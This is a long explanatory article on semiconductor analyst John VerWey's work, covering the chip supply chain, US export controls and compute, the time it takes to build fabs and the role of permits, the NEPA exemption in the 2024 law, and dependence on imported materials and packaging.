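# John VerWey on semiconductor supply chains and chip export controls

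## VerWey's career and the chip supply chain he studies

John VerWey is a US analyst of semiconductor policy. Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon that carry tiny electronic circuits, and nearly every electronic product depends on them. VerWey writes about how companies make chips, why so much of that work happens in East Asia, and what a government gains or loses when it pays for new chip factories or blocks sales to a rival country. The subject matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train and run AI systems on advanced chips that very few companies can produce.

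### Posts and publications

VerWey has spent most of his career in or close to the US government. *John VerWey*, a June 2022 witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists jobs at three trade agencies. He worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, and at the US International Trade Commission, which studies industries and trade for Congress and the president. At the Office of the US Trade Representative, he was staff liaison to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for security risks. He then joined Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory, to advise on export controls, supply chain security and nonproliferation.

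Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, published much of his policy writing. He wrote for CSET as an outside contributor while the laboratory employed him. He was a CSET consultant in 2022, according to the commission's biography. PNNL's *John VerWey Appointed to National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Committee* (2023) lists him as a non-resident fellow of CSET and of the National Bureau of Asian Research. The National Academies committee studied how the Defense Department could secure access to chip production through partnerships with industry.

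His position in late 2026 is less clear. In May 2025, PNNL's *VerWey Selected to Moderate Panel at SCSP AI+ Compute & Connectivity Summit* placed him in the laboratory's Mission Alignment group. CSET's undated profile, *John VerWey*, describes the fellowship in the past tense, while PNNL's undated profile, also titled *John VerWey*, still lists it.

VerWey wrote first about trade and later more about factories. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) traces Chinese state planning for chips back to 1956. In a second part a month later, he concluded that the current plans would not give China an industry able to make advanced chips in competitive volumes. *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* (VerWey, 2019), from the same summer, surveys the companies that build the machines used in chip factories. *The Other Artificial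 Intelligence Hardware Problem* (VerWey, 2022) covers AI's dependence on a single manufacturer. His CSET papers cover permits, packaging and, in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), the history of one machine. He also writes a newsletter, Semi-Literate, where he set out in *Betting the House* how Washington might spend its chip subsidies.

| Date | Work | Publisher |
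|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy: Past and Present* | US International Trade Commission |
| July 2019 | *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* | US International Trade Commission |
| August 2019 | *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy: Prospects for Future Success* | US International Trade Commission |
| October 2021 | *No Permits, No Fabs* | CSET |
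| March 2022 | *The Other Artificial Intelligence Hardware Problem* | *Computer* (IEEE) |
| June 2022 | *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging* | CSET |
| August 2023 | *Through a Glass, Darkly* | CSET |
| July 2024 | *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* | CSET |
| Undated | *Betting the House* | Semi-Literate |

The National Bureau of Asian Research lists two more papers without dates, one on China's own export controls and one on moving critical supply chains out of China.

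VerWey's writing is not official policy. The trade commission papers carry a notice that they represent only their author's views, and he closes the newsletter with the line "the views expressed here are my own". Still, his employer supports the agencies that write and enforce the rules he discusses, and he used to work for one of them. That gives him close knowledge of how the rules operate. He also approaches the subject as someone who has helped run the system, and he mostly asks how to make it work better.

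### One chip, from design to data centre

Making an advanced chip, such as the graphics processors that AI developers buy by the thousand, takes more than 1,000 steps, according to another CSET paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). These steps fall into a few stages.

The chip starts as a design file. Engineers at Nvidia, the US company behind the best-known AI processors, use specialised software to lay out billions of switches called transistors. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Cadence, a large supplier of the software, is American. Khan listed both the software and the licensed blocks as chokepoints for China, meaning steps with so few suppliers that a refusal to sell stops production. At the time, only the United States and its allies could supply advanced versions of either.

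To turn the design into chips, the factory, or fab, buys polished silicon discs called wafers, along with very pure gases and chemicals. One of these chemicals is photoresist, a light-sensitive coating in which the Japanese firm JSR leads.

A fab also needs machines, and a few companies make most of them. According to figures VerWey collected in 2019, five companies took about 63 percent of world sales of chipmaking equipment in 2018: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. That share understates the concentration, because each firm specialises. Applied Materials had slightly more than half the market for chemical vapour deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material. Lam had roughly 60 percent of the market for etching tools, which cut material away, and KLA had roughly 55 percent of inspection and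 process control. A fab can't use an inspection tool in place of an etcher, so a company with a modest share of total sales may still be very hard to replace.

Lithography is the extreme case. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, much as a photographer prints from a negative. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. According to VerWey's 2024 history, the machine makes this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin per second with lasers. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it with nearly flawless mirrors in a vacuum. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It reportedly builds only 15 percent of each one and buys the rest from around 5,000 suppliers, including Zeiss and TRUMPF in Germany. VerWey gives a price of $350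 million, but the news report he cites was about ASML's newer, more expensive model. His market-share figures for equipment are now eight years old and some will have changed, but ASML has kept its hold on EUV. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (April 2026) still called the company the chokepoint for cutting-edge chips.

The fab repeatedly deposits a film, prints a pattern, etches, heats and measures. The process can take more than 300 steps on over 50 types of equipment. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant manufacturer of AI chips. VerWey observed in 2022 that TSMC made all of the most celebrated ones. China's Huawei now sells its own AI processors, the Ascend series, and some experts believe Chinese fabs made them. Those fabs have to work without EUV because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell it to China.

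The next stage is assembly, test and packaging. Workers and machines test the chips, cut them from the wafer, attach each one to a base called a substrate, wire it up and seal it. Companies long treated this as low-cost work and moved it to Asia, where most of the capacity remains, with specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and the American firm Amkor. Packaging has become much more demanding for AI processors because engineers now place several chips in one package to shorten the distance data travels between them. Some of these are high-bandwidth memory chips, which feed data to the processor quickly and come from companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CSET, in its summary of VerWey's packaging paper, attributes the new interest in packaging to the slowing of Moore's law, the decades-old pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled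 about every two years. As transistors shrink more slowly, designers try to gain speed by changing how they join chips together.

The packaged processor then goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Thousands of servers fill a data centre, often owned by a large cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. AI developers either own the machines or rent time on them.

### Foundries and integrated firms

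Nvidia appears at the start of that story and TSMC in the middle because separate companies now often design and manufacture chips. An integrated device manufacturer, such as Intel or Samsung, designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A "fabless" company designs chips but owns no fab, so it hires a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs.

Cost drove the change. VerWey put the price of an advanced fab at $10 billion or more in 2019, and the owner must spend heavily again for each new generation. A foundry can spread that expense over many customers, while a design firm avoids it. Integrated firms still looked dominant in his figures for 2018, with 11 of the 15 largest chip suppliers and about 53 percent of industry sales. Nvidia's forecast sales that year were $9.4 billion, less than a sixth of Intel's.

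But fewer companies were making the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, the largest foundry operator in the US, announced in 2018 that it would stop developing more advanced processes. Intel had funded much of the early work on EUV, but it struggled with its own manufacturing and began using the technology in production only in 2023, five years after the first high-volume use by VerWey's account. Khan concluded in 2021 that without a state-of-the-art foundry at home, American design firms would be unable to produce their best chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign foundries. Much of VerWey's work on new US factories addresses that problem.

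### How a US export control works

An export control bars a sale unless the seller first obtains a licence from BIS. BIS may review applications case by case, or announce in advance that it expects to approve or refuse them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes several ways a sale can come under the rules, and more than one may apply to a single shipment.

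The simplest basis for an export control is the item itself. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of "dual-use" goods, software and know-how, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a chip falls under the strictest controls depends on its measured performance, so the choice of measure matters. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 processor in October 2022, the company sold China a version called the A800, with the speed of the link between processors cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS responded in 2023 by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It also added performance density, which divides that total by the chip's area, so that sellers could not avoid the limit by offering smaller chips.

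A sale can also require a licence because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them even with some goods that would otherwise not require one. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales of design software to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015. Companies can avoid the list's restrictions by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and because BIS never listed Honor, the business could deal with American suppliers again under its new owner.

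Other controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A machine that needs no licence for a factory making simple chips may need one if it is for a military user or an advanced production line. These rules are hard to enforce because the exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew, and customers can lie about how they will use the goods.

The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach because it lets BIS control goods that foreign companies make outside the United States using certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, a Chinese firm might design an AI processor and order it from TSMC. Although no American company is selling anything to that firm, TSMC's production lines contain American machines, so the finished chip can fall under US law and TSMC may need a US licence to ship it from Taiwan to China. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020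 and extended it to more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2024.

A foreign product can also come under US control because it contains enough American parts. According to VerWey's history of EUV, the US government let ASML join an Intel-backed research partnership with the national laboratories in the late 1990s, on condition that it did some manufacturing in the United States and used American components. This condition later kept ASML's machines above the threshold for US jurisdiction. VerWey writes that officials were under political pressure to show that taxpayers' money would not simply build a foreign industry, and had not planned the condition as a technology control.

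### Why a limit on chips is a limit on compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The total available for a job is roughly

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak operations per second of each, *u* the share of that peak the software achieves in practice, and *t* the running time. A ban on the best processors lowers *P*. A ban on chipmaking equipment works more slowly, by holding down both the number and the quality of chips that a country can make for itself. VerWey set out the dependence in 2019: advances in AI rest on advances in chips, which rest in turn on equipment that can make them reliably and affordably.

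If the permitted chip is half as fast, the buyer can use twice as many to reach the same theoretical total, which costs more and uses more electricity. But the extra chips have to exchange data with one another, and time spent waiting for data reduces *u*. Regulators in 2022 were therefore concerned with the speed of the link between processors, but reducing it was an imperfect safeguard. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used Nvidia's H800, another processor modified for the Chinese market, for its language model.

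A company in China can also rent processors in another country's data centre, which a control on shipments alone does not prevent. VerWey argued in 2022 that a decade of better algorithms had made up for relatively slow progress in hardware and had kept people from noticing how exposed AI was to the chip industry. Because TSMC made all the leading processors, he saw a short-term strategic risk and a longer-term risk to innovation. This concentration lets Washington restrict China's compute, but it would also leave American developers short of compute if production in Taiwan stopped.

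## Why chip factories take longer to build in the United States

A government that wants more chips made at home has to wait years for each new chip factory (fab). In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) argued that fabs take longer to build in the United States than in the East Asian countries that make most chips, partly because of environmental permits. Congress was then considering about $52 billion in chip subsidies, and he worried that the money would buy less than Congress hoped if regulation slowed construction.

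### The construction record

VerWey used the World Fab Forecast, a database of fab projects, to measure how long it took to go from the start of construction to the start of production. He looked at about 635 greenfield fabs, meaning fabs on new sites, between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690) and China (701). Fabs in the Americas, most of which are in the United States, took 736 days. Only Southeast Asia was slower, at 781.

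The figures by decade look worse for the United States. Its average build time rose 38 percent, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell by more than half. China built far more fabs over the same period, and its average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

| Country | New fabs, 1990–2000 | New fabs, 2000–2010 | New fabs, 2010–2020 | Average days to production, 2010–2020 |
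|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 43 | 22 | 918 |
| China | 14 | 75 | 95 | 675 |
| Taiwan | 27 | 30 | 27 | 642 |

VerWey illustrated the effect of a delay with the gap between the Americas and Japan, which is 152 days, or about five months. He wrote that a leading foundry could produce roughly 500,000 wafers in that time. That figure is for a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month, and one a fifth of that size would lose 100,000 wafers. Japan is also the least favourable comparison for the Americas. Taiwan's lead was 82 days, or about 270,000 wafers at the same rate. Even so, chipmakers used to introduce a new generation every 12 to 18 months, so a company delayed by a few months could lose much of its lead over a competitor.

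VerWey also counted the largest projects, those with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafer starts per month. China built 32 of them and the United States built none. His text gives 24 for the rest of the world, but his chart shows seven each in Japan and South Korea and four each in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, which makes 22. China also built these large fabs fastest, at 655 days, but that was only nine days faster than the next region.

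VerWey pointed out that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in China. The number of such fabs is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese chipmakers can do. It fits his argument about location better, because the foreign companies could have built elsewhere. Micron, an American company, put its most advanced and highest-volume fabs in Southeast Asia.

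### What a fab needs from its site

VerWey lists seven requirements for a fab. It needs a large plot of land; Samsung's site in Austin, Texas, covers 640 acres. The ground must be still, because vibration from earthquakes, motorways or railways can disturb the machines. By one estimate, a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The power must also be reliable. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, chip factories there shut for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

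A fab also needs skilled workers, good transport and room nearby for suppliers. Shipping one of ASML's EUV machines takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Makers of specialty gases and chemicals often need to set up next to the fabs they serve, and several Taiwanese suppliers planned to follow TSMC to Arizona.

Some governments do much of this preparation themselves. Singapore offers chipmakers industrial estates with power and roads already in place, and finished buildings designed to limit vibration. When Micron was considering a fab in Taiwan, Taiwanese officials helped it acquire land, coordinated the underground pipelines and organised job fairs. VerWey saw this help as a subsidy that the United States had not matched. He noted that GlobalFoundries had recently chosen to expand in Singapore rather than at its site in New York.

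### The permits

Federal laws set many of the environmental standards for a US fab, but state and local governments issue most of the permits, sometimes with comments from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA itself issues less than 5 percent of the country's environmental permits, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

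The Clean Air Act requires a large new source of pollution to get one permit before construction, under a programme called New Source Review, and another to operate. VerWey cited a 2017 White House report that called these air permits the main barrier to timely approval and said the process took 12 to 18 months for some large projects. A builder filling in a wetland or stream also needs a Clean Water Act permit, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. Other federal laws cover hazardous waste, endangered species and historic sites.

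The reviews can overlap. When Samsung applied to expand its Austin fab in 2014, the Corps examined alternative sites, water quality, wildlife and flood risk while the state environmental commission conducted its own review. The project also needed a development permit from the city. In New York, GlobalFoundries' site had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning.

VerWey's example of a better system is the flexible air permit that Oregon gave an Intel fab in Aloha in 1995. The permit capped the plant's yearly emissions of volatile organic compounds, a group of polluting solvents, at 190 tons. It also approved many changes to equipment and processes in advance, as long as Intel stayed within the limits. VerWey wrote that Intel made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed New Source Review permits, and saved "hundreds of business days".

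The regulator's own review, EPA (2016), which draws on a 2001 visit to the plant, weakens the example. The 150 to 200 changes are an annual estimate, and the approvals in question were minor state ones that took up to 60 days. Oregon officials thought many of the changes might have needed no approval, because they rarely asked for one when a change added less than a ton of emissions a year. Intel replied that it would still have had to discuss each change with them, and that a few days' delay could cost it several million dollars. Emissions stayed well under the cap, at 82.5 tons in 1995 and 55.6 in 1999. But the plant's first buildings dated from the 1970s, so the case is about refitting a working fab and is weak evidence of how fast a company can build a new one.

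VerWey wanted the federal government to identify and then change or remove federal permits that duplicate state rules. He also wanted the EPA to offer faster permitting options based on Oregon's plant-wide limits. He called for public investment in the utilities, transport and supplier networks that fabs use. He described environmental review as beneficial to the public and did not propose abolishing it.

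### Do permits explain the gap?

VerWey's construction figures cannot show that permits make US factories take longer to build. He counts from the start of construction and acknowledges that this leaves out the period before it. A US builder should already have its main air permit by then, so the 918 days do not include the months spent waiting for it. The full American wait must be longer than his figures, but so must the wait in Japan or Taiwan, and he gives no permit times for either. Permits can still cause delays after construction starts, for instance when a company changes its plans and needs a new approval, but his data do not separate those delays from any other kind.

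A fab can take longer for many other reasons, such as when the company runs short of money or skilled workers, or slows down on purpose because demand for chips has dropped. Fabs also differ in size and difficulty, but VerWey compares simple averages, except in his count of very large fabs. With only 22 US projects in the last decade, one fab that stalled for three years would raise the average by about 50 days.

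VerWey included only fabs that had reached production by the end of 2020, which excludes abandoned and unfinished projects. Fabs started in 2018 or 2019 could qualify only if they were built quickly. This may make build times look too short for a country with many recent projects, as China probably had. He also left out expansions of existing fabs, which companies such as Samsung and TSMC often prefer to new sites.

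Southeast Asia doesn't fit the argument well. VerWey praises Singapore's ready-made sites, but fabs took longer to build in the region than in the Americas. Singapore may be much faster than its neighbours, but we can't tell from a regional average.

VerWey called slow construction one factor that "may be" underappreciated in the decline of US chipmaking, and he also blamed the rise of Asian foundries. Some later accounts were less careful than his. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* blamed regulation in its headline. *It's Not Just NEPA*, a winter 2023 essay in the policy journal American Affairs, attributed the longer build times above all to regulation, particularly the Clean Air Act. It also misreported the 736-day average for the Americas over all 30 years as the US average for the 1990s.

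A proper test would need the dates when each company applied for its permits, received them, began building and began production. These dates are hard to get. The *American Affairs* essay describes requests for the air permit records of 16 US chip facilities. Many of the requests produced incomplete files. Oregon estimated that its records for Intel totaled 100,000 pages and quoted $7,600 to scan them.

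### NEPA and the 2024 exemption

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. It sets no pollution limits, and it applies to a private company's fab only when a federal agency has a decision to make about the fab, such as whether to help fund it. VerWey warned in 2021 that chip subsidies might count as a "major federal action" and so delay the fabs they were meant to support.

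VerWey was right about the legal risk. After the CHIPS Act passed in 2022, companies that applied for its subsidies faced review under the National Environmental Policy Act. Senator Mark Kelly's office complained in its *Building Chips in America Act Summary* (2023) that even projects already under construction, with their federal and state environmental permits in hand, were subject to this review.

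VerWey's evidence for the length of the delay was weaker. He wrote that NEPA reviews took 4.5 years on average, but that figure comes from 1,276 environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of review. An agency can instead write a shorter environmental assessment if it does not expect serious effects, or apply a categorical exclusion to types of project that rarely cause any. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* (2023) cited a Transportation Department guide that put 90 percent of proposals in the excluded group. Fabs did not qualify for an exclusion at the time, so they needed at least an assessment. In June 2024 the Commerce Department finished a single assessment covering subsidised upgrades within the footprint of existing fabs, and found no significant impact. The 4.5-year average was a poor estimate for subsidised fabs in general, though it was a reasonable warning for a huge project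 on open land.

The 4.5-year average was still in use in September 2024, when Representative Frank Lucas quoted it in a House debate to support an exemption (*Building Chips in America Act of 2023*, Congressional Record, 2024). Representative Jen Kiggans cited a Georgetown study's finding that the United States builds fabs more slowly than the rest of the world. Representative Frank Pallone opposed the bill, calling it "a solution in search of a problem". He quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's testimony that her department was on track to finish every review before it issued any awards. If so, the reviews were not delaying the awards, though some companies may still have held back construction while they waited.

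Opponents also defended the reviews themselves. Representative Summer Lee reminded the House that early chipmaking had left Silicon Valley with more Superfund sites (polluted places on a federal clean-up list) than anywhere else in the country. NEPA lets local people comment before the government pays for a fab near them. In *When Green and Growth Compete*, MacGillivray (2024) listed their likely worries as strain on the power grid, factory emissions, contaminated water and PFAS, chemicals that do not break down in the environment. Supporters answered that fabs would still have to meet federal, state and local pollution rules.

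The bill had passed the Senate unanimously and went through the House by 257 votes to 125, as Data Center Dynamics' *Federally funded US chip fabs to be exempt from NEPA environmental reviews* reported. President Biden signed it on 2 October 2024. Under the U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a CHIPS Act award to an eligible project does not count as a major federal action if any one of these conditions holds:

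- work on the project began by 31 December 2024;
- the support is a loan or loan guarantee;
- the support, leaving aside any loans and guarantees, is no more than 10 percent of the project's total cost.

A company could therefore accept up to $2 billion in grants for a $20 billion fab without a NEPA review of the award. The law also creates a categorical exclusion for some projects on or next to a company's existing site, if they do not more than double the site's developed area or supporting infrastructure. But a project may still need a NEPA review for reasons other than the subsidy, and the law does not change the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act.

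Unlike some subsidised fabs, Micron's planned memory chip complex in Clay, New York, went through a full environmental impact statement. The Commerce Department approved the release of its subsidy only on 16 December 2025, more than three years after the CHIPS Act became law, according to *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, a page from NIST, the agency that houses the subsidy office. The supporting documents include restoration plans for several creeks and a river. VerWey's warning made most sense for large projects on new sites like this one.

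### Air permits and recent projects

The 2024 law may have addressed the smaller problem. A fab with large enough emissions needs an air permit whether or not it takes federal money, according to the *American Affairs* essay. In a 2017 Commerce Department survey of which regulations held manufacturers back most, a Clean Water Act rule ranked first, followed by two Clean Air Act programmes, and NEPA was not in the top ten. The survey covered manufacturing in general, though, and the essay's waiting times are for power plants, which took about 14 months on average to get a New Source Review permit. The case for putting air permits first is still good, because they apply to more fabs than NEPA does and hold up construction directly.

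The Clean Air Act has also done a lot of good. The same essay says the six most common air pollutants fell by an average of 69 percent between 1980 and 2019, and cites an estimate that the EPA's work on air pollution prevents more than 200,000 early deaths a year. It therefore favours procedural changes, such as more flexible permits and permission to start building earlier, over weaker pollution limits.

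Regulators have begun to move toward letting companies start building before they have an air permit. In July 2025 TSMC asked the air quality department of Maricopa County, Arizona, whether it could build the outer shells of new fabs before it had a permit. TSMC builds in three stages: the shell, then the pipes, wiring and cleanroom systems, and finally the connections for the chipmaking equipment. It argued that an empty shell emits nothing. EPA (2025) replied in September that the county could allow this, at TSMC's risk. The county can still refuse the permit or make TSMC rebuild, and it cannot treat the company more leniently because of the money already spent. In May 2026 EPA (2026) proposed a national rule that would let builders start on parts that emit nothing, including certain concrete pads, pipes and wiring, before they have a major air permit.

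If builders can start earlier, VerWey's measure will become harder to interpret. A company that builds a factory's shell and then waits for its air permit will have a longer measured construction time, even if it begins production sooner.

TSMC's first Arizona fab took much longer than VerWey's average for the 2010s. The company started construction in April 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. This is only one project, and we can't tell from the dates alone what slowed it. Other fabs were also delayed. While the Arizona, Ohio and Texas projects were all unfinished, Tom's Hardware reported that Intel's Ohio fabs had slipped from 2025 to late 2026 and that Samsung had delayed its Texas fab because its CHIPS Act money had not arrived.

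## Materials, packaging and dependence on imports

A new American fab still has to buy chemicals, gases and wafers, and another factory has to package its chips before anyone can use them. VerWey's *Betting the House*, a CSET report written after the CHIPS Act passed in August 2022, covers these two ends of the supply chain. He thought, for example, that a subsidised fab in Arizona would add little to US security if it made advanced chips from materials that came from competitor countries and then sent them to Asia for assembly, test and packaging (ATP). A war or blockade that stopped Taiwan's fabs could stop its packaging plants too.

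The argument is strongest for AI chips. A company that lost access to Taiwan could still send ordinary chips from Arizona to be packaged in Malaysia or the Philippines, where American chipmakers already run plants. But AI processors need advanced packaging, and TSMC does 95 percent of it, according to Electronics360's *Packaging materials may be the next AI roadblock* (2026).

### The CHIPS Act money

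The largest item in the CHIPS Act is $39 billion to help companies build factories. VerWey wanted officials to pay more attention to another $15.2 billion, which comprises $11 billion for research and development, $1.5 billion for wireless supply chains and $2.7 billion for other programmes (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

Most of the $15.2 billion was for research, so it could not pay for many packaging plants. But the $39 billion was not only for fabs, since the law also allows support for assembly, testing and advanced packaging, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). VerWey's better point was that the Act gave officials a lot of discretion, which they could use to fund the neglected parts of the chain.

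### Chemicals and gases

A fab may use more than 400 chemical products, and VerWey counted fewer than five suppliers worldwide for almost all of the specialised ones. The difficulty is often purity. For example, American companies make sulphuric acid and isopropyl alcohol, but at the time none made either pure enough for advanced chips.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is another chokepoint. Companies in Asia make nearly all the photoresist that EUV machines need. Inpria, a start-up in Oregon, makes some, but Japan's JSR bought the company, and its output was too small to meet expected demand. DuPont, the other main American supplier, chose in 2020 to expand its EUV photoresist production in South Korea.

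Krypton and xenon are harder to produce domestically because producers capture them as by-products at plants that separate air for steelmaking. A country that wants to produce more of them therefore needs suitable steelworks as well as a purification plant. VerWey cited an industry estimate that chipmakers got 80 percent of their krypton and xenon from China and Ukraine, which got most of theirs from Russia.

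A supplier's nationality can be a misleading guide to where it operates. Linde and Air Liquide are Western gas companies, but both have large operations in China, and Linde valued its property and equipment there above those in any other country except the United States. New fabs would also add to demand. According to one forecast, the supply of chip-grade liquid chemicals would have to grow by 37 to 49 percent over four years.

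Sunlit Chemical was one of the Taiwanese suppliers that planned to follow TSMC to Arizona, with a $100 million plant to make hydrofluoric acid and other chemicals. Yet when TSMC applied for a special customs zone around its fab there, it listed roughly 100 foreign materials and chemicals that no one produced in the United States.

### Packaging and substrates

VerWey put the American share of world assembly, test and packaging (ATP) capacity at about 3 percent and Asia's at roughly 81 percent. US companies that both design and make chips had 59 packaging plants, 48 of them abroad. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) counted 65 plants in North America out of 484 worldwide in 2021, or 13 percent, but put the US share of capacity below 3 percent by revenue. The gap between the plant and capacity shares fits VerWey's description of a US industry made up mainly of Intel's own plants and small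 specialists serving the military.

The United States was also short of substrates, and no American company was among the top 20 suppliers. A processor's contacts are too small and close together to attach directly to a circuit board, so even a finished AI chip is unusable without a substrate, which spreads the connections out through many layers of copper wiring. In an AI processor, the substrate must also carry power and data for several chips and stacks of memory. It needs very fine wires, insulation that does not weaken the signal, and enough strength to survive assembly.

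Most makers of advanced substrates insulate these layers with Ajinomoto build-up film, which has been on sale since 1999 and has a near monopoly. The film is an ingredient of substrates, so a shortage could come from too little film or from too few factories to turn it into substrates. VerWey, however, called the film itself a substrate and said that firms in Japan and Taiwan made it.

VerWey's best-known figure here concerns the factories. He cited an estimate that the industry would need 185 million square feet of advanced substrate manufacturing space by 2025 and would have only 145 million. One Japanese company planned to spend $1.6 billion on a factory of about 2 million square feet. With area in millions of square feet and cost in billions of dollars, the sum is:

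$$\frac{185-145}{2}\times 1.6 = 20\times 1.6 = 32$$

The world would thus need another $32 billion of investment. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's costs to the whole world and treats floor space as a measure of output, even though a factory that makes thick substrates for AI processors will produce fewer of them in the same space than one that makes simple types. The sum is more than twice the $15.2 billion that VerWey wanted officials to use better, so American subsidies could pay for some substrate factories at home but could not close the gap.

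He also estimated that a high-volume packaging plant in the United States would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion. He took the values that American companies gave for their plants in China and assumed that US costs would be at least double. Those values may be well below the price of a new plant, because buildings and machines can depreciate. The estimate now looks much too low for advanced packaging. Amkor's Arizona campus will cost $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn*, although a campus may hold several plants.

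### What VerWey proposed

VerWey wanted subsidised fabs to bring their suppliers to the United States, and officials could require clear commitments from those suppliers to produce more there. He suggested, for instance, encouraging Samsung's substrate subsidiary to build near Samsung's fab in Texas. He also wanted direct support for American production of substrates and circuit boards, especially for AI and other high-performance computing.

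He favoured recycling gases. A fab that captures and purifies its used krypton needs to buy less of it, though it must pay for extra equipment and learn to run it. The government could give preference to fabs with recycling plans that go beyond normal industry practice, or fund a group of companies to develop the technology. He also proposed research into substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that fabs use for etching and cleaning.

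Where American production made no economic sense, VerWey favored spending money in allied countries or encouraging suppliers to move to Mexico. The US government has done some of this. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the State Department used CHIPS Act money to support new packaging capacity abroad. The association expected growth in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe, but thought China and Taiwan would keep the largest share.

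### Finding hidden dependence

Officials have to find a chokepoint before they can spend money on it. VerWey addressed this problem in June 2022 at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Competition in Global Supply Chains*. As an example, he divided an aircraft's supply chain into tiers. The aircraft maker buys avionics from a tier 1 supplier, which buys electronic assemblies from tier 2. Tier 3 provides the chips and circuit boards for those assemblies, tier 4 the machines that make them, and tier 5 raw materials such as silicon. The aircraft maker often knows little about tiers 4 and 5, so it may not notice that several of its suppliers depend on the same mine or refinery.

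His method for assessing these risks has six steps, which he adapted from federal guidance:

1. Decide whether the technology is critical.
2. Map its supply chain, from raw materials to recycling.
3. Identify the current suppliers at each stage and any alternatives.
4. Analyse the threats and weaknesses that come with those suppliers.
5. Decide whether to accept, reject, transfer, share or reduce each risk.
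6. Keep watching, and repeat the earlier steps as conditions change.

VerWey thought government reviews were weakest at the last step, because they usually described a supply chain once and did not update the description.

He then calculated China's share of US imports to show what anyone could learn from public trade data. The Treasury had listed 27 industries that work with critical technologies, and 22 of them had recorded trade. For those 22, China's share fell from 40 percent in 2017 to 36 percent in 2021.

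| US imports | China's share, 2017 | China's share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All the listed industries | 40% | 36% |
| Telephone equipment | 75% | 57% |
| Computers | 66% | 61% |
| Chipmaking equipment | 34% | 15% |
| Semiconductors | 11% | 5% |
| Storage batteries of all kinds | 30% | 40% |
| Lithium-ion batteries only | 43% | 56% |

China's share of storage battery imports rose to 40 percent while the overall share fell. That category includes lead-acid batteries, so VerWey used more detailed customs codes to separate out lithium-ion batteries and found that China supplied 56 percent of those imports. Lithium-ion imports from China had grown from $1 billion to $4.2 billion in four years.

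China's position was even stronger in the lower tiers of the supply chain. It made 80 percent of the world's battery cells and 84 percent of its anode materials, and refined 95 percent of its high-purity manganese sulphate. These shares of world production are not directly comparable with the import figures, but they include Chinese materials that the import figures can leave out. If a Korean company makes a battery with Chinese anode material, US customs may record only an import from South Korea.

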